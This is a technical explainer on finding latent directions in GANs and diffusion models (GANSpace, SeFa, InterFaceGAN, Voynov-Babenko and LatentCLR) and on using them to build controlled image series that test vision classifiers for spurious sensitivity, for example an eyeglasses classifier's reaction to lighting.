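# Latent directions in image generators as controls for robustness testing: GANSpace, SeFa and their successors

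## What is a latent direction, and why would a tester use one?

An image generator is a trained model that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. A latent direction is a fixed vector that a user adds to latent codes, in varying amounts, to change the picture in a consistent way. For example, one direction might turn the head while another brightens the light. Much of the research on latent directions is aimed at image editing, but software testers use them to check whether a vision model's output changes when something irrelevant in the image changes.

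A tester can check whether lighting affects a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of people. The tester generates a face with glasses and then, starting from the same latent code, makes a series of pictures in which the light goes from dim to harsh while the glasses, face and pose stay the same. The correct answer is "glasses" for every picture. If the classifier's confidence falls or its answer changes as the light changes, lighting is affecting a decision it shouldn't.

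Accuracy on a fixed test set would not reveal this shortcut. Developers usually draw the test photographs at random from the same collection as the training photographs. If the people with glasses in that collection happened to sit under brighter lamps, relying on brightness raises the classifier's test score, just as it helped in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous.

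One training procedure can also produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A strong brightness corruption lowered the average to 60.7%, but the copies stayed within a few tenths of a point of each other.

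D'Amour and colleagues call tests like the lighting series "contrastive evaluation". The tester modifies one input in a specified way and compares the outputs within the matched set. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer, still lists this method among the common stress tests for medical and other models.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) show that the weakness in the running example is real. They examined two classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. A ResNet-50 reached 99.70% test accuracy on eyeglasses and a vision transformer 99.17%, but irrelevant features affected both. Lighting intensity and exposure were among those that most affected the transformer, and eyebrow height and clothing were among those that most affected the ResNet.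 Chen and colleagues changed single channels inside the generator and picked those channels for their effect on the classifier, so their result doesn't show whether a direction found without labels would have exposed the weakness.

A lighting series also differs from pixel noise. The best-known attacks on image classifiers add a perturbation too small to see, with a numerical limit on how much the pixels may change. Relighting a face changes almost every pixel visibly and would break any such limit, yet the result still looks like a photograph. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) drew this contrast and gave an example in which a gender classifier labelled a woman's face "male" when eyeglasses were added. Bad lighting can also occur in ordinary photographs, without the deliberate construction that adversarial pixel noise requires.

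### The generator and the edit formula

These methods were first developed for generative adversarial networks (GANs) and later extended to diffusion models. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, which train two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real training images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to police and counterfeiters, each improving in response to the other.

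After training, the user needs only the generator, written G. The user draws a latent code z at random, typically 512 numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and G(z) is the image. To edit that image, the user moves the code before generating. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, give the formula that most of the methods share:

edited image = G(z + αn)

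Here n is the latent direction, usually a vector of length 1, and α is the edit strength, which can be positive or negative. If n controls lighting, a positive α might brighten the face and a negative α darken it. The same n can be used with any z, so one lighting direction can produce a series of test images for each of a thousand faces.

The edit strength α has a practical limit. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a random 512-number code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from the origin along any given direction. A large α therefore produces codes that random sampling almost never would, and the generator's output degrades. In the paper's experiments, pushing a gender edit too far made the face stop looking like the same person.

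### StyleGAN's Z, W and S spaces

A tester can apply the formula in three spaces of StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. The first is the input space, Z, which contains the random code z. A small eight-layer network converts z into an intermediate code w, also 512 numbers long, in a second space, W. Each layer of the image-making part then multiplies w by its own learned matrix and adds an offset to produce style values, which set how strongly each channel (one grid of features within a layer) contributes to the picture. The style values of all layers together make up the third space, S.

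*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) reports 9,088 style values in a StyleGAN2 model that produces 1024 by 1024 pixel images. Of these, 6,048 act on the feature channels and 3,040 on the conversion to red, green and blue.

Mapping codes from Z to W makes it easier to change one attribute at a time. Codes in Z must follow a fixed distribution, and each combination of attributes must take up the same share of that distribution as it does of the training data. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains no long-haired men. No part of Z may then produce one, so the generator has to bend the relation between codes and images until that combination disappears. As a result, a straight line through Z changes several attributes at once. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

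Measurements support this account. Wu and colleagues scored how far each number in the code controls at most one attribute, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) found that S also scored highest in the later StyleGAN3.

Different layers tend to control different kinds of attribute, partly because the resolution increases through the network. The image-making network starts from a learned grid of 4 by 4 cells and doubles the resolution step by step, with two layers at each size and 18 in all. Each starting cell covers a block of 256 by 256 pixels in the finished picture, so the first layers can arrange only large shapes. Later layers add finer detail to that arrangement.

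The effect of each style also stays local. Before a layer applies its own style values, it rescales every channel to mean zero and variance one, which removes the strength the previous style gave that channel. Karras and colleagues reinforced this separation by training their final version with two codes for 90% of the images, one up to a random layer and the other after it.

They then tested the division of labor by copying some layers' styles from one generated face to another:

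| Layers copied | What came along from the other face |
|---|---|
| 4×4 to 8×8 | pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
| 16×16 to 32×32 | smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed |
| 64×64 to 1024×1024 | mainly color scheme and fine texture |

When they copied only the coarsest layers, the original face kept its lighting. In the running example, the glasses seem to enter early and the lighting later, so a tester who feeds the changed code only to the later layers has a fair chance of leaving the glasses alone. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) did something similar in *GANSpace*. One of their directions changed age and hairstyle along with lighting, and it controlled lighting more cleanly once they left the first five layers untouched.

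### Labels before the search, or names after it

The supervised way to find n is to fit a direction to labeled examples of a chosen attribute. The standard method is InterFaceGAN, from Shen and colleagues. They trained an attribute predictor on CelebA, generated 500,000 faces, and used the predictor to score each face for an attribute such as eyeglasses. They kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, because the predictor is unreliable on the doubtful cases in between. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to the latent codes of 70% of these faces. This means finding the hyperplane, or flat boundary, that best separates the codes for "glasses" from the codes for "no glasses". The direction n is perpendicular to that boundary and scaled to length 1, since moving along it is the shortest way across.

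For eyeglasses, the boundary correctly classified 95.6% of the held-out clear cases and 80.1% of the remaining 480,000 faces, so a flat boundary is a very good approximation for clear cases and a decent one for typical faces.

The directions overlapped. The cosine was 0.52 between the eyeglasses and gender directions and 0.38 between eyeglasses and age, where 0 would mean no overlap. Older men in the training photographs wore glasses more often, and the generator had learned this pattern. This is called entanglement, which means that one direction changes several attributes at once. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract from n₁ the part that points along n₂, which gives n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂. In Z, this let them add glasses without altering age or gender.

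Supervised methods only work for an attribute that someone has already thought of and that has a predictor or labels. This is a problem for testers because the weaknesses they don't suspect are the ones that most need testing. For example, a team will only build a lighting predictor if it has already thought about lighting.

Unsupervised methods find directions first and leave the naming until afterwards. GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, applies principal component analysis to sampled codes or features, and SeFa, by Shen and Zhou, factorizes the generator's weights. Neither needs attribute labels or an attribute classifier. Both return a ranked list of directions, and a person looks at what each one does and names it. Härkönen and colleagues describe this as browsing the concepts that the GAN has learned, with naming as an optional, one-time effort. Shen and Zhou found directions for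 brightness, hair color and hair style, which InterFaceGAN could not supply because it lacked predictors for them. A tester would use these methods in the hope of finding variations that nobody had thought to list, without having to label anything before the search.

Wu and colleagues object that users must still look through many directions and pick out the meaningful ones by hand. SeFa can also miss directions. It looks for those that cause large changes, and it found no separate direction for eyeglasses, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses being too small a variation. A tester of an eyeglasses classifier doesn't need that direction, but SeFa could miss some other small detail that makes the classifier fail, and the list of directions wouldn't reveal the omission.

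### What counts as a failure

The eyeglasses classifier in the example is the model under test. The tester also needs a test oracle, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) defines broadly as some means of judging whether a system is correct on a given input. For an ordinary test set, the oracle is the human labels. A generated face has no label, and labeling thousands of them would remove much of the benefit of generating them.

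Software testers get around this with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) uses the sine function as an example. Since sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, even if the tester knows neither correct value. Similarly, the glasses classifier should give the same answer for G(z + αn) as for G(z) whenever n changes only the lighting. This oracle takes little effort to apply, but it is partial, because a broken classifier that says "glasses" to every picture also satisfies it.

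The rule makes sense only for task-irrelevant attributes. Chen and colleagues define an attribute as irrelevant to a task if any two images that differ only in that attribute have the same correct label. For example, lighting is irrelevant to whether a person wears glasses, but it matters a great deal when estimating the time of day.

A spurious attribute is irrelevant to the task but changes the model's output substantially. Formally, one pair of images is enough to show this if the model's raw score for the target class shifts between them by more than a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 40% of the original score in their eyeglasses experiment. By this definition, lighting can count as spurious even if the classifier gives no wrong answers, and which attributes count depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

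A tester can also edit real faces through inversion, which means finding a latent code from which the generator reproduces a given real image. The edit formula then applies as before. The reproduction is only approximate. Wu and colleagues got the closest likeness when they searched for the code in S, but the most natural-looking edits when they searched in W.

The method is worth using if the direction changes one thing that a person can name and the tester still knows the correct label after the change.

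If the "lighting" direction also ages the face, either the light or the wrinkles could have caused a drop in confidence, so the tester has found a failure but not its cause. Chen and colleagues accept that no current generator separates attributes perfectly. When an edit clearly changes the glasses but also slightly alters the nearby shading or the eyebrows, they count it as a change of glasses and ignore the rest.

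An edit that changes the true label does more damage, because the tester then blames the classifier for the generator's error. Shen and colleagues found that the age direction in StyleGAN's W space also adds eyeglasses, and that their subtraction method could not separate the two. If a tester ages a face without glasses along that direction and glasses appear, a classifier that switches from "no glasses" to "glasses" is correct, but an oracle that requires a constant answer will record a failure.

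## How do GANSpace and SeFa find directions without labels?

GANSpace samples many latent codes and ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them. SeFa ranks directions without sampling, by how strongly the generator's weights amplify changes along them. Neither calculation uses generated images.

### GANSpace in StyleGAN

Directions in the input space Z can't be ranked this way, because the random codes z are spread equally in every direction (their distribution is isotropic). Karras and colleagues prescribed no distribution for W, and training spreads the codes w more in some directions than in others. GANSpace uses the main axes of this spread as latent directions.

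It finds them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to describe a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as dimensions. For StyleGAN, the procedure of Härkönen and colleagues has three steps:

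1. Draw random codes z and pass each through the mapping network to get its w. Härkönen and colleagues used a million.
2. Run PCA on the w codes. The result is a matrix V whose columns v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on are the components, from largest variance to smallest.
3. Edit an image by replacing its code w with w′ = w + Vx and generating again.

Here x lists the edit strengths, one per component, and each is zero until the user changes it. If the user changes only xₖ, the formula becomes w′ = w + xₖvₖ, which is the usual edit formula applied in W, with direction vₖ and edit strength xₖ. Computing the components took about two minutes on a good desktop computer in 2020.

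GANSpace measures edit strength, α, in standard deviations of the sampled codes. The first ten or so components work well between −2 and 2, and outside that range the image becomes unrealistic. A later component that controls face roundness works between −20 and 20. A tester therefore can't use the same range of α for every direction.

To test whether the PCA ranking separates anything useful, Härkönen and colleagues took a StyleGAN2 model of cats and split each code's 512 PCA coordinates into the first 8 and the other 504. Fixing the first 8 and randomizing the rest changed the cat and background but kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same. Doing the reverse changed the pose and kept the appearance. They then repeated the test with 8 randomly chosen directions. Randomizing those 8 changed almost nothing, while randomizing the remaining 504 changed almost everything. The contrast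 is easy to see in the example images, but they did not measure it.

In all the models GANSpace examined, only the first 20 principal components make large changes to geometry and viewpoint. Later components change the object's appearance, the background or details, but not the layout. For the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance and are enough to reproduce a face's overall appearance. The other 412 make small but visible changes to shape and tone.

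The coordinates are also close to statistically independent, which PCA doesn't guarantee. Any two of them share at most 0.3 bits of information, while each contains between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. But independent coordinates don't necessarily correspond to separate concepts. In the face model, moving along v₁ both turns the head and changes the person's apparent gender.

### Applying a direction to some layers only

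Härkönen and colleagues found that restricting the edit to some of the generator's layers could often separate such a mixture. Every StyleGAN layer receives its own copy of w, and the copies are normally identical. In a layer-wise edit, the user gives the changed code w′ to a chosen range of layers and the original w to the others. Härkönen and colleagues write E(v₁, 0–2) for moving along v₁ in the first three layers, numbered 0 to 2.

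That edit rotates the head with much less change to gender expression and identity. This is consistent with the layers' different roles, since the later layers still receive the original code and keep rendering much the same person. Other pairings of component and layers have more specific effects. Component v₁₀ in layers 7 and 8 controls hair color, and v₁₁ in layers 0 to 4 controls how high the hair rises above the forehead. Some changes still occur together even when the edit is limited to certain layers, such as a dog's mouth opening when its head turns.

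In GANSpace, a user chooses which layers to edit by trying ranges with sliders and judging the results by eye. An 18-layer generator has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 100 components allow 17,100 different edits. GANSpace finds the directions without supervision, but the clean controls in the paper also reflect a person's search through these combinations.

### GANSpace in BigGAN

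BigGAN is a GAN that generates images of a requested class, such as "husky". It has no mapping network, so it has no W whose unevenly spread codes PCA could analyze. GANSpace instead runs PCA on features inside the network and then finds the corresponding directions in Z.

They first sample codes zⱼ, keep the class fixed, and record the features yⱼ that each code produces at a chosen layer. PCA on these features gives a matrix V and a mean μ, and each image's PCA coordinates are xⱼ = Vᵀ(yⱼ − μ). The components are directions among features, though, and a user can only change the code. For each component k, they therefore use linear regression on a fresh sample to find the code direction uₖ that minimizes

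Σⱼ ‖uₖxⱼᵏ − zⱼ‖²

where xⱼᵏ is image j's coordinate on component k. The vector uₖ estimates how the code changes, on average, when that coordinate rises by one. Editing then works as before, with z′ = z + Ux, where the columns of U are the vectors uₖ.

Härkönen and colleagues took features from BigGAN's first linear layer, the earliest point where the distribution is no longer isotropic. Later layers gave less useful controls. In StyleGAN, PCA on features also worked less well than PCA in W. A replication, *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023), used the same approach for a second GAN, with features from its first convolutional layer.

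BigGAN also feeds the latent code into its later layers, so layer-wise edits are possible there too, although Härkönen and colleagues found these inputs more entangled than StyleGAN's. Directions that produce large movements carry over between classes. For example, component 6 controlled zoom in every class they tested. The effects of later components can vary by class, so a direction that makes the picture bluer might suggest winter in one class and night in another. A tester who labels a direction using images of huskies therefore has to check that the label also fits images of churches.

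### SeFa

SeFa needs only the generator's weights. In most GANs, the first thing that happens to the latent code is a multiplication by a matrix A and the addition of an offset b:

y = Az + b

If a user moves the code by αn, the output of this step becomes

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn doesn't contain z, so at this stage the edit is the same for every starting image. If An is zero, the edit has no effect on y and therefore none on the picture. Shen and Zhou argue that this first step filters out negligible directions and amplifies the ones that matter for the image. They therefore look for the directions that A lengthens most:

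maximize ‖An‖² over all n of length 1

Shen and Zhou solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard technique for maximizing something under a constraint. The squared length ‖An‖² equals nᵀAᵀAn, and the constraint is nᵀn = 1, so they look for the points where the derivative of

nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1)

is zero. The derivative is 2AᵀAn − 2λn, which gives

AᵀAn = λn

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Every candidate n is therefore an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAn = λn by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, because n has unit length. The eigenvalue is the squared length that SeFa maximizes, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

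To find the k best directions, Shen and Zhou maximize the sum of the k squared lengths. Repeating the top direction k times would maximize this sum, but they want different directions, so they take the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the k largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are at right angles to each other because AᵀA is symmetric.

A small example shows the whole calculation. Suppose the code has two numbers and

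A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Then

AᵀA = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), which is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Scaled to length 1, SeFa's directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The matrix A stretches the first by √9 = 3 and the second by √1 = 1. It stretches every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, A turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which has length √5, or about 2.24.

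In StyleGAN, the matrices to factorize are the ones that convert w into each layer's style values. Shen and Zhou choose a set of layers and stack their matrices on top of each other to form one tall A. The squared length then adds up over the layers:

‖An‖² = ‖A₁n‖² + ‖A₂n‖² + …

SeFa ranks directions by how much they change the chosen layers' style values in total, so different sets of layers give different directions. In a model of cars, the bottom layers gave rotations, the middle layers shapes and the top layers colors. A SeFa user chooses the layers before the search, while a GANSpace user computes the components once and chooses the layers afterwards. Someone testing an eyeglasses classifier for sensitivity to light would start with the top layers.

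SeFa takes less than a second per model. It also works on PGGAN, an earlier face generator that has no W. In PGGAN, A is the matrix that turns z into the first grid of features. In BigGAN, the code enters both at the start and at every later layer, so Shen and Zhou treat it as a combination of the two cases.

### Where the two methods give the same directions

SeFa and the BigGAN version of GANSpace return the same directions when the codes are isotropic and the features come from a layer that is linear in z.

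Let nₖ be SeFa's direction k and let sₖ = √λₖ be the factor by which A stretches it. Then Anₖ = sₖpₖ for some vector pₖ of length 1. If each number in z has variance 1 and the numbers are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of y = Az + b is AAᵀ. Its eigenvectors are exactly the vectors pₖ, with variances sₖ², so PCA on the features finds them in the same order. An image's coordinate on component k is

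x = pₖᵀAz = sₖ(nₖ · z)

The regression back to Z divides the average of xz, which is sₖnₖ, by the average of x², which is sₖ². The result is

uₖ = nₖ/sₖ

This is SeFa's direction with a different length. In the small example, GANSpace would return (1, 1)/√2 divided by 3, and (1, −1)/√2 divided by 1. The lengths also match if the user measures edits in standard deviations. One standard deviation along the first component is 3 units of x, so an edit of that size multiplies a vector of length 1/3 by 3 and moves the code by 1.

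BigGAN's first linear layer meets both conditions, so with enough samples GANSpace should arrive there at the directions that SeFa reads off the weights. (If two stretch factors are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane will do, and the methods may pick different pairs.)

*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) proposed the same factorization as SeFa and compared it with GANSpace on BigGAN-deep. The two methods found different directions. GANSpace's were not perpendicular, and several repeated the same effect. The algebra above rules this out for exact PCA on a linear layer, so the cause must be sampling error or features from a deeper, nonlinear part of the network. The second explanation fits the paper's description of GANSpace as working on deep features.

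They also moved codes 3 units along each of the first 50 directions and measured the change in the image with LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference based on a neural network's features. The average was 0.054 for their directions and 0.033 for GANSpace's, so their edits were stronger per unit of movement. This is expected, since their directions were chosen to maximize the response of the first layer, and it doesn't show whether each edit changes a single concept.

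The difference in computing time is clearer. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues needed 14 hours to extract GANSpace's directions and 327 milliseconds to extract their own. Härkönen and colleagues report about an hour and a half for GANSpace on the same type of model, which is still thousands of times longer than 327 milliseconds.

### Where they differ

The codes in StyleGAN's W space are not isotropic, so GANSpace and SeFa no longer agree. GANSpace uses only the spread of the codes, while SeFa uses only how the generator responds to them.

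In the earlier example with matrix A, if the first number in w has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then GANSpace's first direction is (1, 0), whatever A is. SeFa's first direction is still (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees away.

GANSpace gives testers a natural unit for the edit strength α, because PCA measures how far sampled codes spread along each component. SeFa has no such unit because it never samples codes. Codes might vary so little along its top direction that even a modest α gives a code the mapping network would almost never produce. A tester can fix this by sampling some codes and measuring their spread along each SeFa direction, which takes little compute.

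Normalization causes a second difference. Zhang and Schomaker (2022) point out in *OptGAN* that implementations of SeFa usually normalize A before factorizing it, often by scaling each row to length 1. Each row produces one output number, so after this scaling all outputs count equally, however strongly they respond to the code. This can change the ranking completely. For example, the matrix [[10, 0], [0, 1]] stretches (1, 0) ten times as much as (0, 1), but after normalization it stretches every direction equally, so no direction ranks first. In the earlier example, both rows already have the same length, so normalizing them doesn't change the directions.

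Zhang and Schomaker conclude that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the codes. SeFa and PCA on the weights can give different results because PCA first subtracts the average of each column and SeFa does not. In the small example, both columns average 1.5, so subtracting the averages leaves the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). PCA on these rows puts (1, −1) first and gives (1, 1) a variance of zero, which reverses SeFa's order. The two calculations agree only if the column averages are close to zero. That may well be true of a trained matrix with thousands of rows, but the method doesn't ensure it.

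They also state that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA typically give almost identical results if GANSpace has enough samples. The derivation above supports this for GANSpace's feature version when the generator's first layer acts on isotropic codes, as in the text-to-image GAN they study. The derivation doesn't extend to StyleGAN's W.

### Which one works better?

Shen and Zhou compared the methods in 2021 on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. They report three measures:

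| Measure | GANSpace | SeFa |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 7.43 | 7.36 |
| Re-scoring (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| User preference | 41% | 59% |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is used to measure realism. Shen and Zhou expected the two methods to have similar values because they share the generator and the edit formula, which mostly determine realism. The near-tie suggests that neither set of edits damaged the images much more than the other, but it is not evidence about whether the directions are meaningful.

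Re-scoring gives some evidence of what a direction means. An attribute classifier scores the images before and after an edit, and the change in score shows how strongly the direction controls the attribute. SeFa's advantage of 0.05 is modest. With only one overall figure per method, a reader can't tell which attributes account for the difference or how much other attributes changed. The score also depends on how far each edit moves the latent code.

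In the user study, people judged which method changed a given attribute "more adequately" across 2,000 edits. If these were 2,000 independent judgments, chance would rarely move the split more than two or three percentage points from 50%, so the preference for SeFa is real. But people still preferred GANSpace in about two of every five comparisons, and "adequately" could mean that the change was strong or that it left other attributes alone. In the example images, SeFa kept the person's identity and skin color better when turning the head.

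SeFa's inventors ran this test on one face model. An outside comparison from the same year found less uniform results. In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on four image collections in which the true factors behind every image, such as shape or orientation, are known. They took ten directions from each method and trained a second network to predict an image's coordinates along them. Then they computed the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about each factor than the second most informative one does. A score of 1 would mean that each factor has its own coordinate.

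| Image collection | Known factors | GANSpace | SeFa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 3 | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.137 ± 0.017 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.216 ± 0.073 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.160 ± 0.022 | 0.198 ± 0.030 |
| Isaac3D | 9 | 0.190 ± 0.010 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |

On the first three collections, the differences between the methods' scores are small relative to the variation between training runs. SeFa scores much higher on Isaac3D, but Khrulkov and colleagues trained only one generator there, so the small margins of error don't include variation between generators. Seven of the eight scores are below 0.22, which means a typical factor was spread over several coordinates.

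SeFa is a reasonable first choice, mainly because it is very fast and performs about as well as GANSpace or better in these comparisons. GANSpace takes only minutes on StyleGAN, so a tester can also run both and look through the directions each one finds.

### What a ranking by size leaves out

Both methods rank directions with large variation first. In GANSpace, an attribute's rank depends on both how common it is and how far it moves the code. Suppose, as a simplification, that a share p of faces has some attribute and that having it shifts the code by a distance d. The attribute then adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. If half the faces have it, it adds 0.25d². If one face in twenty has it, it adds 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much. A rare attribute therefore ranks much lower than an equally visible common one, and testers often want to try rare conditions.

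Some of the edits in GANSpace's examples use low-ranked principal components. White hair comes from v₅₇, applied to layers 7 to 9, and face roundness comes from v₃₇, so a tester who examined only the first 20 components would have missed both.

SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses in PGGAN. The closest was the direction that changed gender. In StyleGAN, however, Shen and Zhou used a SeFa direction to remove eyeglasses from real photographs. Whether an attribute is large enough for SeFa to find therefore depends on the generator.

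Khrulkov and colleagues raise the related objection that both methods effectively ignore all but the first few layers. SeFa does include later layers' style values when it stacks the matrices of every StyleGAN layer, but it measures the change in those values before the convolutions turn them into an image. A small change in style could have a large effect on the image, and neither ranking would reflect it.

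These methods cannot find directions for variation that the training images lacked. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021) note this limit for all PCA-based methods in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*. In the FFHQ photographs, for example, every face is aligned to the same position. In the StyleGAN2 model trained on them, Härkönen and colleagues found components that rotate the head but none that shift it sideways or up. To test a classifier on off-center faces, a tester would have to shift the generated image instead.

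## How else can directions be found in a GAN?

GANSpace and SeFa both favor directions with large variation. Other methods optimize other criteria, such as how easily a network can tell two edits apart or how well an edit stays inside one part of the picture. A tester who uses a different criterion will find directions that control different attributes.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

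Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, look for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish. They keep the generator fixed and train K directions, n₁ to n_K, together with a second network called the reconstructor. At each step they draw a random code z, a direction number k and an edit strength α between −6 and 6. The reconstructor receives two images, G(z) and G(z + αnₖ), and guesses which direction separates them and how far the code moved. With k̂ and α̂ for the two guesses, training minimizes the average of

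L(k, k̂) + 0.25 |α − α̂|

where L is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong classifications. The directions change during training too, so they drift towards effects that the reconstructor doesn't confuse.

Without the second term, training can produce a direction that turns every picture into the same fixed image, which is easy to recognize but useless. If the reconstructor also has to recover α, the picture must change gradually as α grows. On a generator of handwritten digits, people judged 47% of the directions interpretable when the term had a weight of 0.25, but only 27% when it was removed. A weight of 2 was no better (25%), because most directions then did the same thing, such as zooming.

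The directions' length needs a limit for a similar reason. A very long shift gives almost the same image from any starting code, which makes the reconstructor's task easier, so training without a limit lengthens the directions. Voynov and Babenko therefore fix each direction's length at 1. For some generators they also keep the directions perpendicular to each other (orthonormal), which gave a more varied set on BigGAN.

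They compared the learned directions with random ones and with the coordinate axes of Z, training a new reconstructor for each set. Eleven people with a machine learning background also judged every direction. A direction counted as interpretable if it did the same thing to different images and changed one easily understood factor.

| Generator | Reconstructor accuracy: random | coordinate | learned | Judged interpretable: random | coordinate | learned |
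|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Accuracy improves on every generator, but the human scores are much less impressive on the two that a tester would be most likely to use. On celebrity faces, people found the learned directions about as interpretable as random ones. On BigGAN, the plain coordinate axes did nearly as well as the learned directions. High accuracy doesn't guarantee interpretability, because on anime faces a reconstructor could pick the correct random direction from 128 possibilities 85% of the time, although the judges found none of the random directions interpretable.

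The loss doesn't penalize directions that consistently mix attributes either. A reconstructor can distinguish a direction that changes lighting from one that changes age, but it can also distinguish a direction that makes faces older and brighter from one that makes them older and darker. A tester needs the first pair, but the second can reach an equally low loss.

The learned directions on BigGAN are more varied than the random ones. Most of the interpretable random directions changed geometry, and all of those were zooms. Among the interpretable learned directions, 45% changed geometry, 35% texture and 20% color. The judges accepted 30% of the learned directions when the number of directions, K, was 15, and 69% when K was 120. A reconstructor with only 15 options can succeed without the directions becoming very specific. Larger values of K tend to add duplicates.

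One of the BigGAN directions turns the background white and leaves the object unchanged. This is useful for testing an object classifier, because the background shouldn't affect whether it recognizes a bird. Voynov and Babenko instead used the direction to make training data for a segmentation network, labeling the pixels that turned white as background. On real photographs, the network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that used only image-level labels. This is better evidence that the direction preserves objects than a few attractive examples, since a direction that often damaged the object would have produced poor training masks.

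### Comparing changes in features

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, keep the idea of distinguishable directions but drop the reconstructor. They apply each of K edits to each of N codes and record the generator's features at a chosen layer before and after. The difference, fᵢᵏ, describes what edit k did to image i. The loss for that difference is −log(P/Q), where

P = Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ), over the other images j ≠ i

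Q = Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ), over all images j and all other edits l ≠ k

Here sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to it. P is large when the same edit has a similar effect on different images, and Q is small when different edits have different effects. This is a contrastive loss, a common tool for learning without labels. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so the loss doesn't penalize an edit for being faint.

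On two graphics cards, training took about 20 minutes for 32 directions on BigGAN and 12 minutes for 100 on StyleGAN2. The simplest version learns a fixed vector for each edit, as in the usual formula. Two others compute the vector from the starting code, one using a matrix and the other a small neural network. The neural network version found three different kinds of smile, but its direction for the same edit differs from face to face.

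Yüksel and colleagues showed 100 people the BigGAN edits for one bird species and reported that roughly 80% of the directions were meaningful. This figure counts every direction people didn't reject. On average, they answered "yes" for 14.37 of the 32 directions (45%) and "maybe" for another 10.

In a re-scoring test on StyleGAN2 faces, LatentCLR's smile direction lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.11 when applied in reverse. GANSpace's direction lowered it to 0.05, and SeFa's only to 0.50. As in Shen and Zhou's comparison, the edits may differ in size and the scores don't measure other attributes, so a tester can't use them to judge which direction best isolates the smile.

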